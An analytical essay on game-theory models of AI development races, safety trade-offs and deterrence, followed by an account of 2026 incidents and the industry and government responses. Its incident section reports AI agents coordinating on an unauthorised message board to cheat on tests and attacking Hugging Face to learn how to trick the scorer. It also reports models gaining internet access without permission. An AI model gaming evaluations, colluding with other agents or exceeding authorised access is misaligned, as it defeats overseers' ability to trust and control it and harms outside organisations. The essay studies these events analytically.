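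Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate the effect of luck. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the United States was putting far more money into the work. That summer the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was improbable, but some of them still worried until the first test in 1945.

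The history fits the model but is weak evidence for it. The United States had entered the war in the meantime, which would have made it hurry anyway, and publishing results isn't the same as taking precautions. Albert Einstein's later regret illustrates the other effect of information. He said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

### When safer technology increases the danger

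In these models each competitor chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), instead models a race with no time limit. Two states gradually learn more about a technology, partly by luck. At each stage a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or, once it has learned enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. A state that waits may learn to use the technology safely, but its rival may win first.

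Stafford and colleagues find that a close race is sometimes safer than one with a clear leader. A state that is behind can compete only by using versions of the technology that it barely understands. If it badly wants to avoid losing and the technology has a reasonable chance of working, it takes the risk. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the danger falls. But a state that is too far behind to win, or that can live with its rival's victory, waits, so the race becomes more dangerous if that state catches up.

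This partly contradicts Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, for whom the closest races are the worst. The results differ because catching up only reduces the leader's margin in Armstrong and colleagues' model, while in Stafford and colleagues' model the follower also learns how to avoid accidents. A company that caught up by copying a rival's AI model might gain the power without learning how to avoid accidents, so Stafford and colleagues' more optimistic result might not apply to it.

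Stafford and colleagues also show how safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. Both states use the technology at every stage if its most powerful available version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster per use. If the risk is slightly higher, the state that is behind prefers to wait. Reducing the risk from just above 17% to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Further reductions make a disaster less likely, because both states are already using the technology at every stage and can't use it more. Reducing enmity, by contrast, never increases the overall risk of disaster in their model.

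### When disaster is worse than defeat

For Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a disaster is at most as bad as defeat by a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues drop this limit, because losing control of a superintelligence could be far worse than losing a contest between states. Their paper is a preprint from May 2026 that has not had peer review. Each of two states either races or pauses, and the model uses the following quantities:

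- s is the chance that a state which races and wins keeps control of its system. A state that pauses has s = 1.
- C is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. Both states pay it, whoever caused the disaster.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead in capability determines who wins.
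- P is a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. It equals 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the state's lead, so evenly matched states have P = 0.5.
- B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ. A state that races while its rival pauses wins with probability P/(P + (1 − P)e^(−B)).

Roussel and colleagues set s at 0.85, which means that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. With σ at 0.1, B is 1.5. A state that races against an equal rival that pauses then has an 82% chance of winning, and the rival has 18%. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), a state can expect the following payoffs:

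| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Only this state races | Only this state pauses | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

The row for C = 1 is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the rival does. The row for C = 4 is a trust dilemma. When C is 10, pausing is better even if the rival races.

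Two thresholds separate these cases. An evenly matched state pauses if its rival pauses when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(0.5)/(1 − s) − 1

and pauses even if its rival races when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(0.5)/(1 − s) − 1

Roussel and colleagues present their results as charts. The payoffs above and the thresholds below are home-made calculations from their formulas.

| s | W | σ | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
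|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.1 | C of 1.59 or more | C of 8.86 or more |
| 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

When W is 1, a safe defeat is worth 0. The top row therefore means that a state races whatever its rival does if the gap in value between safe defeat and disaster is less than 1.59 times the gap between victory and safe defeat. A government that imagines an expensive but recoverable accident might well put C below 1.59. One that takes human extinction seriously might put C above 8.86, and would then stop whatever its rival does.

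Between the two thresholds, the worse a state thinks the disaster would be, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will pause. With the values in the top row, a state with a C of 2 should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will. It needs to be 31% sure at a C of 4, and only 7% sure at a C of 7. Two governments that are both very frightened of losing control could therefore keep an agreement even if each was only half sure that the other would comply.

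A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both thresholds because a state has less to lose by coming second. Greater uncertainty also lowers them because racing adds less to the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that luck has the same effect.

### Why safer racing has two effects

Raising s from 0.85 to 0.95 cuts the risk from racing to 5%. This raises the first threshold, so a state is more tempted to race while its rival pauses. In the model a safer racer is also slower, so its chance of winning falls from 82% to 62%. Racing now adds 12 percentage points to the chance it would have if it paused, down from 32. But the chance that it causes a disaster falls proportionally more, from about 12% to 3%, so it takes a worse disaster to deter the state from racing alone.

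The second threshold falls because a state loses less by pausing alone. Its chance of beating a racing rival is 38% instead of 18%, so it has less need to race in self-defence. Pausing alone lowers the chance of disaster by only 2.7 percentage points when s is 0.85 and 1.9 when s is 0.95, because the racing rival will probably win anyway. That benefit shrinks by less than a third, while what the state gives up by pausing shrinks by more than half.

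Suppose two equal states put C at 2 and trust each other enough to pause. If engineers raise s to 0.95, each state prefers to race, whatever the other does, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 5%. Stafford and colleagues describe this effect. But if the states put C at 7 and had been racing out of mistrust, the same improvement would lead both to pause, and the risk would fall from 15% to zero. Safety research can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on what the states would have done without it.

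### When one state is ahead

Unequal states can make different choices. With s = 0.85, W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before, a state with a lead of 0.2 has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. If C is 2.5, the leader prefers to pause even if its rival races, because it still has a 62% chance of winning and would win safely. The weaker state prefers to race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The chance of disaster is then almost 6%, all of it from the weaker state.

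Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It resembles the position of the capable laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, and it makes a treaty between unequal states harder because the weaker state wants something in return for giving up its best chance. An agreement that fixed their positions would suit the leader but might have little appeal for the weaker state.

### How the results depend on the assumptions

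"Pausing" in this model works like slow and perfectly safe development, not a complete halt. When two equal states pause, one of them is certain to build a superintelligence, and each has a 50% chance of being the one that does. A pausing state can even beat a racing one.

Suppose instead that a pause stopped all work. If both states paused, each would keep what it had, which might be worth 0.5. If only one paused, the other would certainly win. With s at 0.85 and W at 1, a state would pause alongside its rival when C was at least 2.33, not far from the original 1.59. But it would never pause alone, because if its rival raced, the risk of disaster would be 15% whatever it did, and only racing would give it a chance of winning. So the result that a sufficiently frightened state would stop by itself depends on the assumption that it could still win while pausing.

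Abraham and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. In their model, both countries lose c if either one hurries, even if the cautious country wins. A country therefore can't reduce the danger once its rival has started to hurry, and its best response is always to hurry as well. This argument depends on whether an AI system that comes second can still cause a disaster. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one state succeeds, but they acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own system.

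Both models also assume that cutting safety makes a developer faster. This may often be true, since tests take time, but an accident can also make a developer stop, as OpenAI did for a time in 2026. Abraham and colleagues note that minor accidents could also turn the public against the technology. If cutting safety didn't make a developer any faster, B would be zero and neither state would have a reason to race.

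A further assumption is that both sides agree about the danger. If one government puts C at 4 and its equally capable rival puts it at 1, the rival races whatever happens. The first government would have kept to a joint pause, but a C of 4 is too low for it to stop alone, so it races too. One sceptical government is enough to undo the pause, and the other government's scientists can do little about it unless they persuade the sceptical side.

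The 15% risk is very uncertain. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Typical forecasts of human extinction were around 5%. But s represents how much more dangerous a race would be than slow development, and neither figure measures that. Moving s from 0.85 to 0.95 almost doubles the first threshold, so the model can't show whether today's governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma.

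### Repeated choices and sabotage

Governments can also change their minds as they watch each other. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. Until it does, the countries earn something each round from ordinary progress in AI. They can agree to be cautious and threaten to hurry permanently if the other side cheats.

This threat works better when AGI is far away, because a government that believes AGI is about to arrive has little reason to fear punishment later. The first example, in which a single choice gave a prisoner's dilemma, can be repeated over many rounds, with each country earning 5 a round if both are cautious, 3 if both hurry, and 8 if it hurries alone. If there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, a country can expect 115 from keeping the agreement and about 93 from breaking it. If the chance is 70%, it can expect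 about 72 from keeping it and 75 from breaking it.

The result also requires that both sides do better in the meantime when both are cautious than when both hurry. That could be true if hurrying wastes money or causes damaging accidents, but companies that are earning more each year from faster progress might think they gain more by hurrying. A country must also be able to detect cheating before it can punish it.

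*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic about repetition. In Root's basic model, the United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds, and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology to others.

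The two RAND papers may differ on repetition partly because the countries in their models can punish each other in different ways. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the worst a country can do to its rival is race faster. A country that fears sabotage or attack may not survive long enough to benefit from a reputation for restraint. But Root's model also supports the main point on which the others agree, that a large enough shared danger can give rivals a reason to cooperate.

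### An experiment with human players

All these models assume that states calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in a simple race for money. The researchers recruited 338 participants online and paired them, with each player representing a company. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward by 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5 steps and paid more than twice as much that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever had gone further by the end won 100 units of the game's currency. The players could see each other's earlier choices and positions.

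The winner risked losing everything it had earned in the race, in proportion to how often it had chosen unsafe development. For a player who chose it every time, the researchers set the risk at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance came true. Players with a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those with a maximum of 60%. Players who had taken more risks in a separate gambling task were not significantly more likely to choose it.

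The design of the race makes the first result less surprising. Against an opponent who was always safe, a player could win a nine-round race with a single unsafe choice, which carried only a 10% risk of losing the winnings even in the 90% group. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people ignore a large danger, because they could win while taking little risk.

The researchers found the effect of falling behind when they looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a player would do so were about 1.8 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

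Position had a weaker effect. When both players had just been safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to take the same person's chance of choosing unsafely from 50% to about 57%. This result barely passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.048) and did not pass when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another. The paper's title makes the finding sound more general than it is.

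The evidence for imitation fits the trust dilemma fairly well, since players in that dilemma should hold back when others do and race when others race. But the researchers caution that their figures show associations, not that one player's choice caused the other's. Each player's earlier choices influence the opponent, so each may partly be reacting to the other's response to those choices.

The experiment also left out the central danger in the models, that a state losing control of a superintelligence could destroy its rival too. An unsafe player in the experiment could lose only their own winnings. People might take more risks if others shared the harm, or fewer if they cared about those others.

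## What AI companies and governments did when control failed in 2026

Several developers saw their own systems escape control in 2026. If doubts about control make racing less attractive, those developers should have wanted to race less afterwards. Roussel and colleagues' model predicts, more specifically, that a lower chance of keeping control makes a competitor more willing to pause alongside its rivals but less willing to pause alone. The model is about states, but companies face a similar choice.

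### Hugging Face and the other incidents

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had been taking tests of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an unreleased internal research model.

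Three researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the tests, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026). Nobody had asked them to attack it, and their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

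OpenAI's agreement with the researchers covered only the agents' behaviour, so the inquiry did not assess the company's safeguards. But OpenAI's own report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers his company's incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe. He accepts that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

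### How long the pauses lasted

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from doing research work in which they could run code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported.

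On 20 September another research model gained limited internet access without permission, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after a pause that it said lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of agents searched OpenAI's defences for weaknesses, and the company repaired those they found. But METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs to other weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

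During the second pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It restarted its own runs three days later. It said it was still working towards a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the nuclear and aviation industries use.

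The same week, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Mowshowitz noted in his weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, that OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 26 November. OpenAI may have corrected the fault, but shelving the earlier model seems to have delayed the company by only a month or two.

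Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it postponed pretraining its next model until at least January, though some smaller research continued. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving models to safety and security work and more than 100 other employees were doing the same.

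| Company | What it held back | Length | Release in the same months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | GPT-6.2 Astra, by 26 November |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September |
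| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November |

These releases don't prove that the pauses were empty. Before they stopped anything, the companies had already trained most of what they released in the autumn, and a delay in pretraining affects customers only months later.

The pauses may also matter less than the safeguards that followed them. OpenAI now monitors its advanced models whenever they use tools in training and testing, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing they need. If all of OpenAI's computing were monitored this way, monitoring would take up a sixth of the total, or almost nine weeks' work a year. The true share is smaller, but even half that would be about 30 days a year, more than the 25 days of the two pauses.

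### The calls to slow down

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He did so because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He added that pacing did not mean halting training.

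Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed with him, according to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and OpenAI has since let in "at least some form" of them, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

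On 30 November, Amodei called for a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had already begun a 14-day version on its own. A few hours after Amodei's proposal, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people.

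METR had meanwhile found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. At that speed, even in a year with a complete six-week stop, the other 46 weeks would produce what once took 92. The finding isn't evidence that Anthropic ignored Amodei's advice, because he published his first essay while METR was still at work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI had sped up the company's research.

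Google, which had also endorsed slowing down, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both raised their 2026 spending plans in July, Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported. But companies order data centres years ahead, so a change of mind in September would hardly show in these figures yet.

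In August, Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* He conceded that the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement. A company that slowed down could still be overtaken.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected new restrictions. Two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei thinks it encourages steps similar to his embedded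 evaluators, but it sets no limit on the pace of development.

The United States and China have also begun to talk about the danger. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their trade negotiators discussed AI in September. At the end of that week, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported a White House statement that the dialogue would meet by November. According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, a somewhat different goal from restraining it.

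Before the two presidents' November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would take the US-China dialogue on AI further there. The dialogue's aims include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit includes this agreement, and it doesn't mention a meeting of the dialogue itself. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, but said "we have to be careful".

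The two governments had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported the agreement days before anyone knew of the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have started this diplomacy, though it may have made the talks more urgent. Exchanging test methods and reporting incidents takes little effort and slows nobody down, but in a trust dilemma it could still help by reassuring each side about the other.

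### Fear, liability and advantage

The effect of the incidents is hard to isolate because several other things changed at about the same time. OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might reach the company's critical level of hacking ability, and gave this as a second reason for its August pause. AI research was speeding up, and the two leading companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

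OpenAI's response shows some evidence of real fear. By its own account, it restricted its research models immediately after the July attack, weeks before it announced any pause, so it did not act only for show. But its repairs were meant to keep agents inside their test environments, and it resumed training once engineers had finished them. This looks more like fear of another break-in than of the shared catastrophe in the theoretical models, which a few weeks of repairs would not remove.

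Legal risk and damage to reputation would have led to much the same repairs. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, although its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them might sue. Liability makes a developer bear some of the harm it does to others, which increases its own loss (L in the earlier sum) and gives it a selfish reason to take care. Liability works less well for the largest dangers, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

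Investors may have either encouraged or discouraged slowing down. AI shares fell after the September essay, which made slowing down look expensive. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day its delay made headlines in November. But index funds had to buy the stock that day because a major share index was adding the company, as the critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches) acknowledges.

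The post also points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when pretraining would have started. It still argues that there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. According to the prospectus, the delay was to protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei's essay gives a second reason, which is better alignment, or making the model behave as intended. So the delay was partly about controlling who can use the model, which protects Anthropic's business whether or not the company fears its own model.

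The delay was also not a response to an incident. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic acted in advance, to hold itself to a higher standard. The delay is therefore better evidence of general caution than OpenAI's emergency stops, but weaker evidence that a visible failure changes minds.

### Who gains from restraint

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the proposed law would protect the companies that are already ahead. He argues that when rules target developers that can afford many lawyers, those developers end up writing the rules and shutting everyone else out. He also objects that Amodei thinks a lot about how to control AI but not at all about how to control the officials who could switch it off.

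Amodei's proposed law would apply only to the most advanced developers, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That answers the complaint for small companies, but not for a company that is about to join the leaders and would then face audits and resident inspectors for the first time. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days is harder to explain as self-protection, because it would mainly affect whoever had just built a much more capable model, and a follower could use that time to catch up.

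Amodei also wants to keep controls on chip exports and limit Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. Those measures would slow followers directly, and his first essay promised extra time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This doesn't prove bad faith, because a sincerely frightened developer and a cynical one trying to stay ahead would both ask for a law that bound their rivals. Martin describes the companies as caught in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down while the other carries on.

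Amodei argues for a law because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger the public. His answer to people who doubt Anthropic's motives is to let outsiders study the company. METR's study of the company's speed is an early example of what outsiders can learn, although Anthropic removed a good deal from the published version. McCandlish said the removed passages were commercially sensitive and could have shown competitors how to go faster.

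The desire to catch up explains some of the other companies' conduct. Meta trails the leaders, and its chief executive saw no need for a general slowdown. But in November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence, and xAI, which also trails, had supported Amodei. A trailing company may favor a slowdown if it expects the leaders to have to slow down the most.

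Amodei believes that a safety-minded company influences the others most when it is in front, which gives Anthropic a further reason to race even when it thinks the race is too fast. He admits that being in front also speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Amodei for asserting without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

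Other critics want much more than pacing. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating a joint slowdown. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing the race. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years.

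Amodei hopes for much less time, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability. But he says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Unless export controls lengthened that lead considerably, even the shorter slowdown would use it up, and the United States would then need China to slow down too.

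## Why better control can sharpen rivalry, and what sharing it changes

Much of the extra time Amodei wants would go into making AI systems do what their owners intend. If that work succeeds, the owners will be safer, but other governments may feel threatened, because an AI system that always follows orders is a better weapon than one that sometimes acts against its user. Better control makes a technology more valuable to its owner, and rivals have more to fear as the owner's military power grows. Rivals that can't catch up may decide to attack before the technology is finished.

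### Attacking before the rival is ready

War is destructive, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it would expect to win. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that a country growing stronger can't commit to not using its strength later.

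In an example with invented numbers, two neighbouring countries share something worth 100 a year for ten years. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, in which each side would lose 50 and the winner would take the full value for the remaining years. Fighting at the start is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 50 = 450 to each country. Sharing equally is worth 500, so neither attacks.

Now suppose that in a year one of them will finish a weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90%. From then on it can expect 0.9 × 900 − 50 = 760 from a war and will accept no less in a settlement, which leaves its neighbour at most 140. Even if the country building the weapon hands over the whole 100 in the first year, the neighbour gets only 240 by waiting, whereas it can expect 450 from attacking now.

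The rising country would also rather avoid this war, and would promise to go on sharing equally. But once it has the weapon, it gets 450 by keeping the promise and 760 by breaking it. The neighbour can see this in advance, so even a sincere promise doesn't reassure it. Peace lasts only if war would do enough damage, in this case at least 155 to each side.

The example assumes the weapon will work. If the rising country might be unable to control it, the result depends on whether a failure of control is harmless and leaves the two countries equally strong, or is a disaster that leaves the neighbour with −500. The table shows the most the neighbour can expect if it waits. Attacking is always worth 450, assuming it ends the project.

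| Chance that the weapon obeys its owner | If failure is harmless | If failure is a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 510 | −240 |
| 50% | 420 | −80 |
| 100% | 240 | 240 |

When failure is harmless, better control causes the war, because the neighbour waits at 25% and attacks at 50%. When failure is a disaster for both, the neighbour attacks in every row, but it has the strongest reason to attack when control is worst. Making AI easier to control should therefore sharpen rivalry if governments expect an uncontrolled system only to malfunction, and ease rivalry if they expect it to endanger everyone.

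Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) adds that a country chooses whether to arm. If the rising country knows that its neighbour will notice the project and attack, it does better not to start. War then comes mainly from poor information. Suppose the neighbour can't tell whether a secret project exists, and the two countries share equally in the first year. Waiting is worth 500 to the neighbour if there is no weapon and 190 if there is one, so it attacks once it thinks a weapon is more than about 16% likely. At that level of suspicion, an attack would find no weapon about five times in six. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the United States justified largely by weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

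Governments attack less often than this logic might suggest. The United States alone had nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. It also considered striking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964, but decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, though the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid led Iraq to begin a more determined secret programme. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Unlike the two leading countries in AI, neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

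### Katzke and Futerman's case against racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Advocates of an American race to build it assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should regard a race as extremely dangerous.

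To be decisive, the advantage would have to arrive too suddenly for others to catch up and would have to defeat nuclear retaliation. A nuclear-armed rival would then see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres and chip factories behind it. The United States could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would have nobody to race. It could try to hide the project, but the size and electricity use would make that very difficult. Or its rivals might hold back from attacking because they thought they could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

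If rivals can steal the research by spying, the United States loses its lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

The same assumptions make losing control more dangerous. A system that could defeat any army would be the worst one to lose control of, and a sudden leap in its ability would leave engineers the least time to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman also fear that even an obedient superintelligence would give a few people too much power over their own country.

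Because of these dangers, they call the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is at least 11% sure that its rival will, so even inspections that are far from perfect could give it enough confidence.

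This encouraging result depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If better control raised that payoff from 2 to 8, a state would need to be at least 33% sure that its rival would not race before holding back itself. Above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would do better to race even if it were certain that its rival would not.

Katzke and Futerman give another example that is much less hopeful. In it, the United States is 90% confident that it can control a superintelligence, and thinks China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States doesn't. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. The United States builds, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% risk, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build. If engineers cut the risk of losing control to 2%, it would have to be more than 98% sure to hold back.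 The example leaves out the danger of war and the threat to democracy, which they think would lead both countries to prefer restraint. A government that discounted those dangers would become harder to restrain as its engineers got better at control.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that major powers would sabotage any rival that seemed about to dominate the world through AI. If the rival kept control of its system, it could overpower them, and if it lost control, they might all suffer. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried state could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, then openly attack power plants or data centres if these warnings failed.

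Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state would act before its rival succeeded, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, so the threat doesn't depend on retaliation in the way nuclear deterrence does. They suggest that states should focus on deterring "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. They also think sabotage is feasible, because the best data centres are too big and hot to bury easily and security at most AI companies is very lax.

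AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe a rival's progress reliably than the proposal assumes. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show how good its software is. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks recursion could finish within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, which would leave time to act. But AI systems are likely to take over research gradually, so rivals could disagree about when the dangerous stage had begun.

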